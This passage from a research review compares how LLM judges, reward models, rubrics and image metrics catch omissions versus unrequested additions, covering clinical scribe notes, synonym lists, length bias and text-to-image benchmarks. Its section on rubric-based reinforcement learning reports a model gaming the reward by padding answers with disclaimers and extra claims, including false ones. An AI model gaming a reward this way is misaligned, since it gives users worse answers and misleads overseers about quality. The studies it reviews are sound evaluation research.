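2. A second pass removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity, leaving about 38 per note.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is fully present, partly present or absent.
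4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. The GEPA prompt, with room to reason and a rule that flags any note scoring below 10 out of 10, caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. It costs about a tenth as much per note, but it gives only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact. Both clearly beat the best of the eight designs, which caught 8.3% with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, but they still miss most omissions.

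When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts but still asked for one overall score, discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list raised it to 0.786. By this estimate, the list accounts for roughly a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

Averaging the verdicts can also hide an omission. One missing fact out of 38 lowers coverage by less than three percentage points, which is easy to miss among other small differences between notes. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6% of omissions in a held-out part of the benchmark, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. A rubric reward that averages many criteria could have the same problem.

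Fox and colleagues built the benchmark by listing facts, which may favor methods that do the same. But a cruder recipe with different prompts and a fact list from a different model did about as well on the same held-out pairs (0.801). A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. However, the physician co-wrote the paper, and no independent clinician has judged whether the planted omissions would count as failures in practice.

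### A recipe that reverses the asymmetry

That cruder method follows RAGAS, an open-source library for evaluating AI output. It extracts about 62 facts from the transcript, checks each one against the note, and reports the share covered. On the full evaluation set, this coverage score reached 0.817 on omissions but only 0.665 on added or altered content, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Even 0.665 probably overstates how well the recipe detects pure additions. An invented sentence leaves coverage unchanged, so the recipe should do no better than guessing (0.5). An alteration removes a listed fact, so it should be about as easy to detect as an omission (0.817). With 95 additions and 107 alterations, the weighted average of those two figures is 0.67, almost exactly the measured score. The same calculation gives 0.66 for the pipeline's coverage score, which was 0.661. This is an inference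 from pooled results, but it suggests that a judge scoring only coverage cannot detect pure additions.

The recipe therefore supports the idea that a judge penalizes errors it can find by working through a list. The output itself serves as the list for finding additions, since the judge can check each sentence against the source, but finding omissions requires a separate list. The recipe is also a poor detector as it stands. No real note contains all 62 facts, and the recipe's default rule flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

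Results with the GEPA prompt show that a judge can get better at finding one of these errors without getting worse at finding the other. When allowed to reason, the judge using this prompt scored 0.670 on omissions and 0.978 on added or altered content.

### Repeated facts and real notes

When the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, the pipeline flagged none of 57 notes and the GEPA prompt flagged four. These omissions can still matter, even though the information survives. Across the benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading in 90% of such cases. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section while the diagnosis still refers to it, and a clinician who reads only the examination section would not see it.

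Fox and colleagues also tried both methods on notes from their audit of three commercial scribes. They had run the same 142 consultations through the products and collected 565 notes. Twelve searches found 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. A panel of two models, instructed to reject any finding it defensibly could, confirmed about a tenth of those 5,898, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one confirmed error.

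The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, and the GEPA prompt flagged 85.1%. But they also flagged 22.4% and 44.2%, respectively, of the notes in which the panel had confirmed no errors. With a stricter threshold, the GEPA prompt caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Developers would therefore have to set the threshold again for each source of notes.

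Some of those false alarms may be real omissions, because the panel was especially reluctant to confirm omissions. It upheld 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. Fox and colleagues attribute this difference to how objectively each kind of claim can be checked. The panel's strict standard also excluded real errors. A physician reviewed nine findings that the panel had rated important but rejected, and all nine were real failures, though not necessarily omissions. The panel's reluctance may also partly explain the low share of omissions in the audit.

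### Longer reasoning and other judge models

Most of the clinical results come from a single family of GPT models answering without reasoning. On the held-out pairs, allowing a long chain of reasoning raised the plain completeness judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. It barely changed the score for a detailed prompt that Fox and colleagues wrote by hand to find omissions (0.635 to 0.649). Combining reasoning with the pipeline's fact list gave 0.699, still below the 0.786 that the pipeline reached without reasoning at the checking stage. Reasoning also improved the detection of added and altered content, so it didn't close the gap, although that part of the test had only 20 pairs.

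Reasoning has similarly uneven effects on edited documents. On AbsenceBench, it improved scores by 7.9% on average but used about 8,000 extra tokens per document. Tong and colleagues found that reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 find deleted lines in contracts but rarely helped Gemini 3.0 Flash.

Fox and colleagues reran two of their eight designs with a Gemini model, and the asymmetry remained. The two designs scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content, but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. One of them caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, which none of the eight designs had done with the GPT model. Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off, so this difference may be due to either the model or the reasoning.

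### When the reviewer has to think of the missing item

A clinical judge can draw its list from the transcript, but a reviewer checking whether a set of acceptable answers is complete may have no such source. Chen and colleagues gave models a word's definition and a proposed list of synonyms, and asked which words to remove and which to add. Some lists were complete, some had two wrong words added, and some had two correct words removed.

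| Reviewer | Planted additions caught | Planted omissions caught | Words added per complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The six- to sevenfold difference mentioned earlier comes from the two smaller models. The ratio fell to 2.3 for the largest model, but that model also added an average of more than five words to lists that were already complete. Some of its apparent skill at finding omissions therefore came from adding words indiscriminately.

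GPT-5.1 looked much more balanced, catching 86% of additions and 57% of omissions, a ratio of about 1.5. On an easier task, in which the reviewer saw 15 candidate words and a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", it caught 94% of additions and 64% of omissions, a similar ratio. But it also added words to lists that were already complete, including 84% of those in the synonym task and 54% of those in the easier task.

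Chen and colleagues subtract these false-alarm rates from the detection rates, which leaves additions 20 to 30 percentage points above zero. Omissions score 9 points in the easier task, which could be chance, and −27 points for synonyms. The subtraction is harsh on omissions, because catching one means naming the particular word that was missing, while adding any word to a complete list counts as a false alarm. Some of the synonyms GPT-5.1 added may also have been correct but absent from the reference dictionary. The model recovered many missing words but couldn't tell complete lists from incomplete ones, so its proposal to add a word is poor evidence that anything was missing.

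In the easier task, GPT-5.1 still made many mistakes even though it could see all 15 candidate words. Similarly, the clinical judge improved only a little when its prompt included the fact list.

When a judge isn't given a list of possible items, omissions are harder to find partly for a logical reason. Chen and colleagues show that a reviewer who can perfectly judge whether any given item belongs still can't certify that a set is complete, unless it can check every possible item or knows how many there should be. To find an omission, it has to think of the missing item first. If reviewers mostly remove items, repeated review will make a set more precise without restoring missing items.

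Models often write incomplete lists, which limits any method that relies on them to list what should be there. Reasoning can help if a clear rule defines the list. When GPT-5.1 had to write out all the words that satisfied a rule, reasoning raised its F1 from 0.673 to 0.976, presumably because the model could check each candidate in turn. Chen and colleagues measured this effect when models wrote lists, not when they reviewed them. Reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write tests for a program from a description of what it should do. It raised the F1 of Claude Opus 4.8's tests from 0.650 to 0.864 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

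## Do text reward models and rubrics pay for saying more than was asked?

Rubric-based rewards usually favor saying more than was asked, because they give credit for each item on a list and rarely deduct anything for material outside it. Reward models trained on comparisons are less consistent. Many favor longer answers, but several recent ones penalize them. In one detailed study, a medical model wrote nearly three times as much after rubric training. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original.

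### Length as a stand-in for coverage

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher regardless of their quality. An answer can get longer by covering more of the request, which repairs omissions, or by adding things nobody asked for. Raters' choices don't record their reasons, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward both.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a public set of human preferences in which people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so a reward model that always chose the longer answer would beat chance. In the curve they fitted, reward rose steadily with length among short answers, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly for very long ones. One would expect that shape if length partly stands in for coverage, since an answer that already covers the request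 has little left to gain. But the curve is based on length alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise was due to requested content.

Training can turn a mild bias toward length into much longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning from human feedback doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that took length into account raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. That gain was at least comparable to the gain from standard training, so the extra text was evidently unnecessary for a high score.

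### Information and padding

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer's quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the request). GPT-4 answered 805 instructions under various prompts and also judged the results against its own ordinary answers.

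When Hu and colleagues pasted the same answer three times, which adds no information, the result won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details lost heavily to the originals, even though their information mass was about equal. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Prompting GPT-4 for relevant, logical and richly detailed answers raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

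So this judge rewarded relevant information, not length itself. But the user may not have asked for that information. The prompt for detailed answers told the model to cover all relevant aspects, which could mean filling gaps or adding things the user didn't need. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose the long answer and people chose the concise one.

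Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared models with people more systematically. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger while the rest stayed roughly the same. The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's opinions, and vagueness. For each feature, three people, four reward models and three LLM judges judged each of 100 pairs of answers.

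The models had a fairly mild preference for the verbose version, choosing it 60.1% of the time. The sample pair shows how hard it is to lengthen an answer without adding information. The short answer lists better heart health, stronger muscles and less stress as benefits of exercise. The verbose one adds jogging, cycling, a daily duration and a stress hormone, details that some readers would welcome.

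A vague answer in this study touches on many aspects of a question without being specific about any, so it appears to cover a lot. On the vagueness pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features, a stronger feature correlated with slightly lower human preference (−0.12 on average) but higher preference from a reward model (+0.36). The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

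Some newer reward models err in the other direction. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

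None of the five did. The oldest model, built on DeBERTa, performed at chance when both answers were of ordinary length but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was verbose, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several of the newer models were less likely to choose a correct answer when it was verbose, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. It would be reasonable to prefer the shorter of two correct answers here, since a school math problem doesn't need 477 words, but preferring a wrong answer because the correct one is wordy is a failure.

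### How a rubric rewards extra material

A rubric should be harder to satisfy with padding because it rewards particular content. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges used rubrics to grade six sets of answers. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.60 for every judge. But the three sets that averaged about 520 characters per answer scored no better overall than the three that averaged 230 (0.868 against 0.875). The judges apparently gave credit for the criteria an answer covered, whatever its length. Rubrics can therefore still reward writing more when the extra text covers more criteria.

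*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, follows a model during training on that incentive. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and an LLM judge, called the verifier, marked whether each answer met each criterion. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

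Each subject had one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong verifier agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of criteria, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The panel was not used in training.

In symbols, the rubric score described earlier is

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (over wₖ > 0) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over wₖ < 0)] / Σ |wₖ|

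where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Every weight in this study's data was positive, so the second sum was empty and the reward was simply the weighted share of criteria met. Absence criteria still existed, but with positive wording, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

If the model adds a paragraph that satisfies another criterion, the reward rises by that criterion's share of the total weight. A paragraph that satisfies no other criterion leaves the reward unchanged, and if the verifier makes no mistakes, the reward falls only if the paragraph breaks a criterion the answer had met. The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt, so a long answer had many more chances to raise the reward than to lower it.

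Mahmoud and colleagues measured this imbalance by having an LLM classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The table shows each kind's share of the weight in the training rubrics, and the share of each kind that the model satisfied before and after training.

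| Criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Obeys a constraint | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
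| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The classification is approximate. One of the style criteria calls for "clear, jargon-free language", which an answer satisfies partly by leaving out jargon. But even if every style criterion counted as an absence criterion, presence criteria would still carry 79% of the weight. The absence criteria also only partly guard against additions, because a true but irrelevant paragraph passes any test of factual correctness.

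Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, improved most, and a model can append one to almost any medical answer. Specific facts, which carry half the weight but require knowledge, improved much less.

### Two verdicts on the same answers

During the medical training run with the strong verifier, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from eight stages of training. Longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was essentially uncorrelated with meeting absence criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also made more factual claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims hardly varied with the number of presence criteria met, so the additional errors came mainly from making more claims.

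The three panel models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 medical prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the judges favored the trained model with the rubric and the original without it, while the reverse happened on only eight.

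The rubric-free judges also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The last column shows the change when they scored the same models' answers to HealthBench prompts.

| Dimension | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
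| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

In this report's terms, the trained model made fewer omissions and more additions. The rubric-free judges preferred the original model in the other three runs as well. The trained model came closest in the science run with the strong verifier, where it won 37.6% of comparisons. The smaller decline on HealthBench may not be due to its larger share of absence criteria, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the prompts also differ.

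The rubric-free judges had no list of what each answer should contain, but their instructions told them to look for padding, off-topic material and false claims, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Their verdict therefore fits the explanation that judges penalize additions when told what is unwanted. It is weaker evidence that patients or doctors would find the answers worse, because no people took part in the comparison.

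Mahmoud and colleagues found that meeting more presence criteria was correlated with longer answers and more false claims, but they state that this does not establish causation. A direct test would be to train the same model on a rubric with more absence criteria, which they leave to later work. They also ran each configuration only once.

### Testing the explanation

These results look inconsistent with those from clinical notes, where LLM judges found additions easily and missed most omissions, because most of those judges lacked the list of required items that a rubric supplies. With a rubric, a response that omits an item fails that item's criterion, but an addition that no criterion mentions isn't penalized.

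If this is right, deleting an important item should lower a rubric reward, and adding something no criterion covers should leave it unchanged. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests almost exactly this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how an ordinary rubric reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Reword without changing the meaning | about +1 |
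| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Adding the needless test did not lower the reward, as the explanation predicts. Deleting the key recommendation should have lowered it, but changed it no more than rewording did. In a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, failing one more lowers the score by 3.3 points, so in most cases the deletion probably didn't change any verdict. Either no criterion covered the recommendation, or the answer had already failed the one that did, or the judge inferred the advice from the rest of the answer.

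Judges sometimes infer content that an answer leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a verifier credited a criterion and all three models on a panel rejected it. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another 18%, the answer never made the required statement, but the verifier inferred it from context. During training, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. A list of criteria therefore exposes omissions only if the judge checks each item strictly.

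In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding correct and relevant material that no criterion covered raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. The reward has no term for anything outside the rubric, so the extra text must have led the judge to mark more criteria as met. Some of those verdicts may have been correct because the new material happened to overlap with a criterion, while others may have been lenient, like those of verifiers that accept an answer for being on the right topic.

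### Are missing penalties the main problem?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the split verdict to what the rubric leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes it to adding up scores across criteria, since a model that misses the most important criterion can make up the points by meeting several easy ones. The paper trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded it on HealthBench in two ways. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria specific to each case, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training had not used. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

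They then kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only when an answer met all the criteria in a group. The physician score recovered to 34.9. It rose to 36.7 when the judge instead gave one overall score for the whole checklist. Neither change adds an absence criterion. A version with rewritten groups scored 34.5 without new penalties and 36.8 when each group could also lose its credit for a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. Making answers 42% shorter under the ordinary reward left the score at 27.1.

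So the way a rubric combines its criteria explains much of the damage, at least in medicine, and these particular penalties made a smaller difference. But no version came close to the untrained model's 54.1, and even with penalties, answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Points still added up across groups, so extra material still raised the score.

The writing model's result is harder to explain. Its rubrics also rewarded unrequested material, yet training improved its score on the held-out measure by 16.0 points, while the medical, science and dialogue models got worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests this may be because writing models work new material into the text instead of tacking it on. It may also matter that a story has no fixed list of required facts, so readers can welcome an invention that would be a fault in medical advice.

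### When rubric training doesn't lengthen answers

Rubric training without a length penalty can make responses grow without limit, as happened in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) when the researchers removed the penalty. But in *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on rubric rewards shortened a health model's answers from an average of 683 tokens to 364. Another version, whose reward came from rubrics written by people, averaged 425.

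In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) also found no steady growth in answer length when they trained a model to follow detailed instructions. At the best checkpoint, answers to the validation prompts were 33% shorter than at the start, although length showed no clear trend over the training batches. Scores improved most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, which a model can often meet without adding content. Rubrics therefore seem to encourage additions mainly when more content earns more credit, as it does in the medical rubrics.

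Evaluators have begun to correct scores for answer length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the length-adjusted score for two versions of HealthBench as s − c(ℓ − 2,000), where s is the raw score, ℓ is the answer's length in characters and c is a small constant. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the deduction is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on clinical data raised its raw score from 39.4 to 49.3 but its adjusted score only from 35.7 to 40.3, because its answers grew by more than half. The formula deducts as much for a needed warning as for padding of the same length, so it corrects for length without identifying unrequested additions.

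### Does it help to tell the judge what is unwanted?

A judge told that an answer should not be too long may still miss answers that are. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of chatbot answers in 100 synthetic conversations. It recognized 70% of the answers labeled too brief but only 14% of those labeled too long. Judges that easily find an invented fact in a clinical note can therefore still overlook acceptable material that makes an answer too long. An invented fact contradicts the transcript or has no support in it, but how long an answer should be depends on how much the user wanted. A language model wrote the conversations and their labels, so the result may partly reflect two models' different ideas of a suitable length.

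Some judges penalize additions without being told to. GPT-4 rejected unrelated details in Hu and colleagues' comparisons even though no rubric prohibited them. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a reward that uses no list of any kind. A model reads only the answer and tries to reconstruct the instruction, and the reward is the F1 overlap between its reconstruction and the real instruction. Off-topic material leads the model to reconstruct a different instruction, which lowers the score. The researchers saw no matching growth in answer length during training. An addition that stays on topic could still go unpenalized, because it may make the original instruction easier to guess.

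## Do image raters and reward models penalize missing objects more than extra ones?

Most automatic image metrics penalize a missing object and ignore an extra one because, like rubrics, they check the output against a list of requested items. Several even score an image higher when it shows something the prompt ruled out. Evidence about human raters is more limited, because the raters for a large dataset that covers both errors used a scale that already ranked missing objects as worse. In image editing, the original picture shows what should stay the same, but AI judges still assess unrequested changes less reliably than requested ones.

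### Turning a prompt into questions

A question-based metric splits the prompt into small questions, which a vision model answers from the image. The prompt "a red bicycle beside a blue bench" becomes five questions, one for each item counted earlier, such as whether there is a bench and whether it is blue. The score is the share of questions with the right answer, so it measures how much of the prompt the image covers. An image that matches the prompt but adds one dog or ten still scores 5/5, because no question is about dogs.

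*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that widely used metrics such as TIFA and Davidsonian Scene Graph reward an image for each element of the prompt that it contains.

To find extras, a metric has to start from the image as well as the prompt. Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built such a metric in *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. A parser breaks the prompt into triples such as "cat, on top of, sofa", and a language model turns them into questions with known answers. Separately, one vision model finds the main objects in the image and another describes their colors, shapes, textures and relationships. These findings form a graph, which a language model uses to answer the questions. Because the graph includes objects missing from the prompt, the metric can also report extras.

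Kasaei and Rohban argue that checking only for requested elements gives a lower bound on performance. This bound applies to the image's content, since perfect coverage means that the image contains at least what the prompt requested (R ⊆ D in the earlier notation). A check for extras would establish that it contains at most that (D ⊆ R), and an image has to pass both checks to match the request exactly. If extra objects are faults, a score that ignores them can be too high but not too low, so the score is an upper bound on quality.

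They apply the argument to relations as well as objects. A model given "a man and a dog" may always draw the man walking the dog on a leash, although the prompt doesn't specify what they are doing. Their short position paper establishes that these metrics can't detect extras, but it has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often extras occur or how much people mind them.

### A human scale that ranked the errors in advance

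Qin and colleagues also collected human scores for 12,000 images, which three versions of Stable Diffusion had generated from 1,000 prompts. Each prompt described at least two objects with particular attributes. Annotators used this scale:

| Score | Image |
|---|---|
| 7 | Matches the prompt perfectly |
| 6 | Contains objects the prompt did not mention |
| 5 | Has one or two wrong attributes |
| 4 | Has more than two wrong attributes |
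| 3 | Has one or two missing objects or wrong relationships |
| 2 | Has more than two missing objects or wrong relationships |
| 1 | Is off-topic or unintelligible |

An image with one missing object lost four points, while an image with extra objects lost only one, no matter how many it had. Extra copies of a requested object didn't count as extras.

Qin and colleagues chose this order themselves, reasoning that a model's most basic task is to understand which things the prompt names and how they relate. They considered wrong attributes and extra objects more tolerable because these errors were more frequent, which is a weak reason, since a common error can still be serious. The scores can't show whether people mind missing objects more, because the annotators followed a scale that already treated missing objects as worse. Tuning a metric to match these scores would build in the same assumption.

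The annotators agreed less about extra objects. When Qin and colleagues asked them which unmentioned objects were unnecessary, they reached no consensus. A model asked for a table, for example, usually adds chairs and cutlery, and a chair beside the table may be part of what the prompt implied or a distraction from it.

That disagreement also limits how closely an automatic detector can match the raters' labels. The best version of the graph-based metric, which used GPT-4 on about a tenth of the images, had an F1 of 0.81 for missing objects and 0.45 for extra ones. Two cheaper versions scored 0.76 and 0.79 on missing objects, and 0.33 and 0.36 on extras. Part of the gap between missing and extra objects may therefore come from the labels rather than the metric. The image generators and vision models in this study are several years old.

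### Drawing what the prompt only mentions

An extra object is easier to call an error when the prompt implies that it shouldn't be visible. Huang and colleagues tested such cases in November 2026. They call it "over-realization" when an image shows something the prompt mentions, but in a way the prompt doesn't call for. If a user writes that a coach is as fierce as a tiger, a tiger in the picture is an addition even though the prompt mentions one, because the user didn't ask to see it.

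The benchmark has 698 prompts of four types. The table shows the range of error rates across eight image generators and the pooled rate on a separate set of 397 prompts that real users wrote.

| What the prompt does with the object | Example | Prompts | Wrong images | Wrong images, users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it out | A bathroom with no horse in it | 200 | 2–64% | 60% |
| Places it in someone's thoughts | A woman at a station imagines a dead friend arriving | 75 | 53–89% | 51% |
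| Uses it in a comparison | A coach as fierce as a tiger | 237 | 32–62% | 28% |
| Hides it from view | A toy frog inside a closed drawer | 186 | 69–95% | 80% |

Over all 698 prompts, the generators' error rates ranged from 41% to 73%. The three proprietary systems got at most 12% of images wrong on the first type but did badly on the others. On users' prompts, they also often failed at negation, perhaps because users mostly rule out a feature of the subject ("faceless", "without laces") instead of a separate object.

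The benchmark's failure rates are high partly because of how its prompts were selected. Templates supplied the negation prompts, but people wrote the rest, and a prompt entered the benchmark only if Gemini got at least one of three images wrong and a second reviewer agreed. The users' prompts weren't filtered this way, so they are better evidence of how common the failure is. However, prompts of these types made up only about 2% of a random sample of 10,000.

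Claude Opus 5 labeled the images. Its judgments of whether an image was right or wrong agreed with human labels almost as closely as two people's agreed with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 against 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It was somewhat too strict on the users' prompts, where a human check of 202 images lowered the four estimates to 51%, 42%, 26% and 68%. To check whether the objects would have appeared anyway, Huang and colleagues replaced each one with a blank in the prompt. No generator then drew the object in more than 9% of images of any type.

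They divide the errors into disruptive and silent ones. A disruptive error stops the picture from making sense, as when the coach has a tiger's head. A silent error leaves a coherent picture with something extra in it, such as a tiger on the team's banner. Some of the disruptive cases are debatable. When a prompt describes Tom reading a letter that says "I miss you", generators often turn the page toward the viewer. The annotators counted this as an error because Tom could no longer read the letter, but a user who specifies the words may well want to see them.

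### Which image does each metric prefer?

Huang and colleagues tested the metrics on pairs of images that the same open-weight generator had made from the same prompt. In each pair, one image was correct and the other showed the object when it shouldn't have. They recorded how often each metric scored the wrong image higher. A metric unaffected by the extra object would do so half the time.

| Metric | All pairs | Ruled out | In thoughts | In a comparison | Hidden |
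|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 64% | 75% | 56% | 60% | 38% |
| PickScore | 66% | 72% | 67% | 60% | 50% |
| HPSv2 | 65% | 65% | 72% | 70% | 38% |
| VQAScore | 33% | 5% | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| LLM judge | 12% | 0% | 27% | 33% | 17% |

CLIPScore converts the prompt and the image into vectors and measures how similar they are. A horse in the image raises its similarity to a prompt containing the word "horse", and the metric apparently gives little weight to a "no" before the word. VQAScore, which uses a model that answers questions about images, handled "no" well but usually scored the wrong image higher when the prompt mentioned the object in a thought or a comparison. The LLM judge, Claude Opus 5 rating how well the image matched the prompt, performed best by a wide margin.

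Even the LLM judge chose the wrong image half the time when the error was silent, compared with 6% when it was disruptive. VQAScore chose the wrong image in 80% of silent cases. A judge may therefore penalize an extra object mainly for spoiling the scene, and overlook one that fits in. The overall percentages have margins of error of 8 to 13 points, and those for particular prompt types are less certain because they come from fewer pairs.

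Huang and colleagues didn't ask people to choose between these pairs, so their results don't show whether people like the extra tiger. PickScore and HPSv2 are reward models trained on people's choices between images, but both start from versions of CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, and may have kept its tendency to reward anything that matches a word in the prompt.

The metrics can also penalize an image for correctly leaving out an object, by treating any mention of the object as a request to show it. For prompts that placed an object in someone's thoughts, images that omitted the object had an average VQAScore of 0.59, while those that included it in a way that disrupted the scene averaged 0.71. Images that showed the object as a thought, for instance in a thought bubble, scored highest, at 0.81.

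An instruction to leave an object out helps only if the image generator can follow it. Huang and colleagues added a sentence such as "No tiger should appear in the image" to the thought and comparison prompts. GPT-Image-1.5 then drew the object in 14% of images for thought prompts, down from 89%, and in 8% for comparison prompts, down from 57%. Five open-weight generators drew it about as often as before for thought prompts (85%, compared with 86% before) and more often for comparison prompts (66%, up from 54%).

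An image generator can draw an object that shouldn't appear even when its language model understands the prompt. Qwen-Image uses a language model to read prompts. When Huang and colleagues asked that model whether the object in a comparison would be visible, it correctly answered no for 84% of the prompts, but the generator still drew the object in about two thirds of its images. For the open generators, 2% of the images were wrong when an automatic rewriter removed the object's name from the prompt, compared with 38% when it stated that the object was absent.

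### Deducting points for invented elements

A benchmark can penalize extras directly by giving them negative weights. In August 2026, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, compared four image generators on 48 difficult prompts in this way. For each image, GPT-5.4-Pro wrote between four and eight positive criteria from the prompt, worth 1 to 10 points each, and negative criteria for faults such as invented objects and garbled text, which cost 1 to 10 points each. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then decided which criteria applied. The score is

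max(0, (points earned − points deducted) / points available) × 100

This formula gives no credit for avoiding a fault, unlike the rubric formula in the first section. Suppose the bicycle prompt awards one point for each requested object and deducts one point for anything unrequested. The image with the dog and the image without the bench each score 50, and the image with the chair scores 0. A blank canvas also scores 0, whereas the earlier formula gave it a third of the marks.

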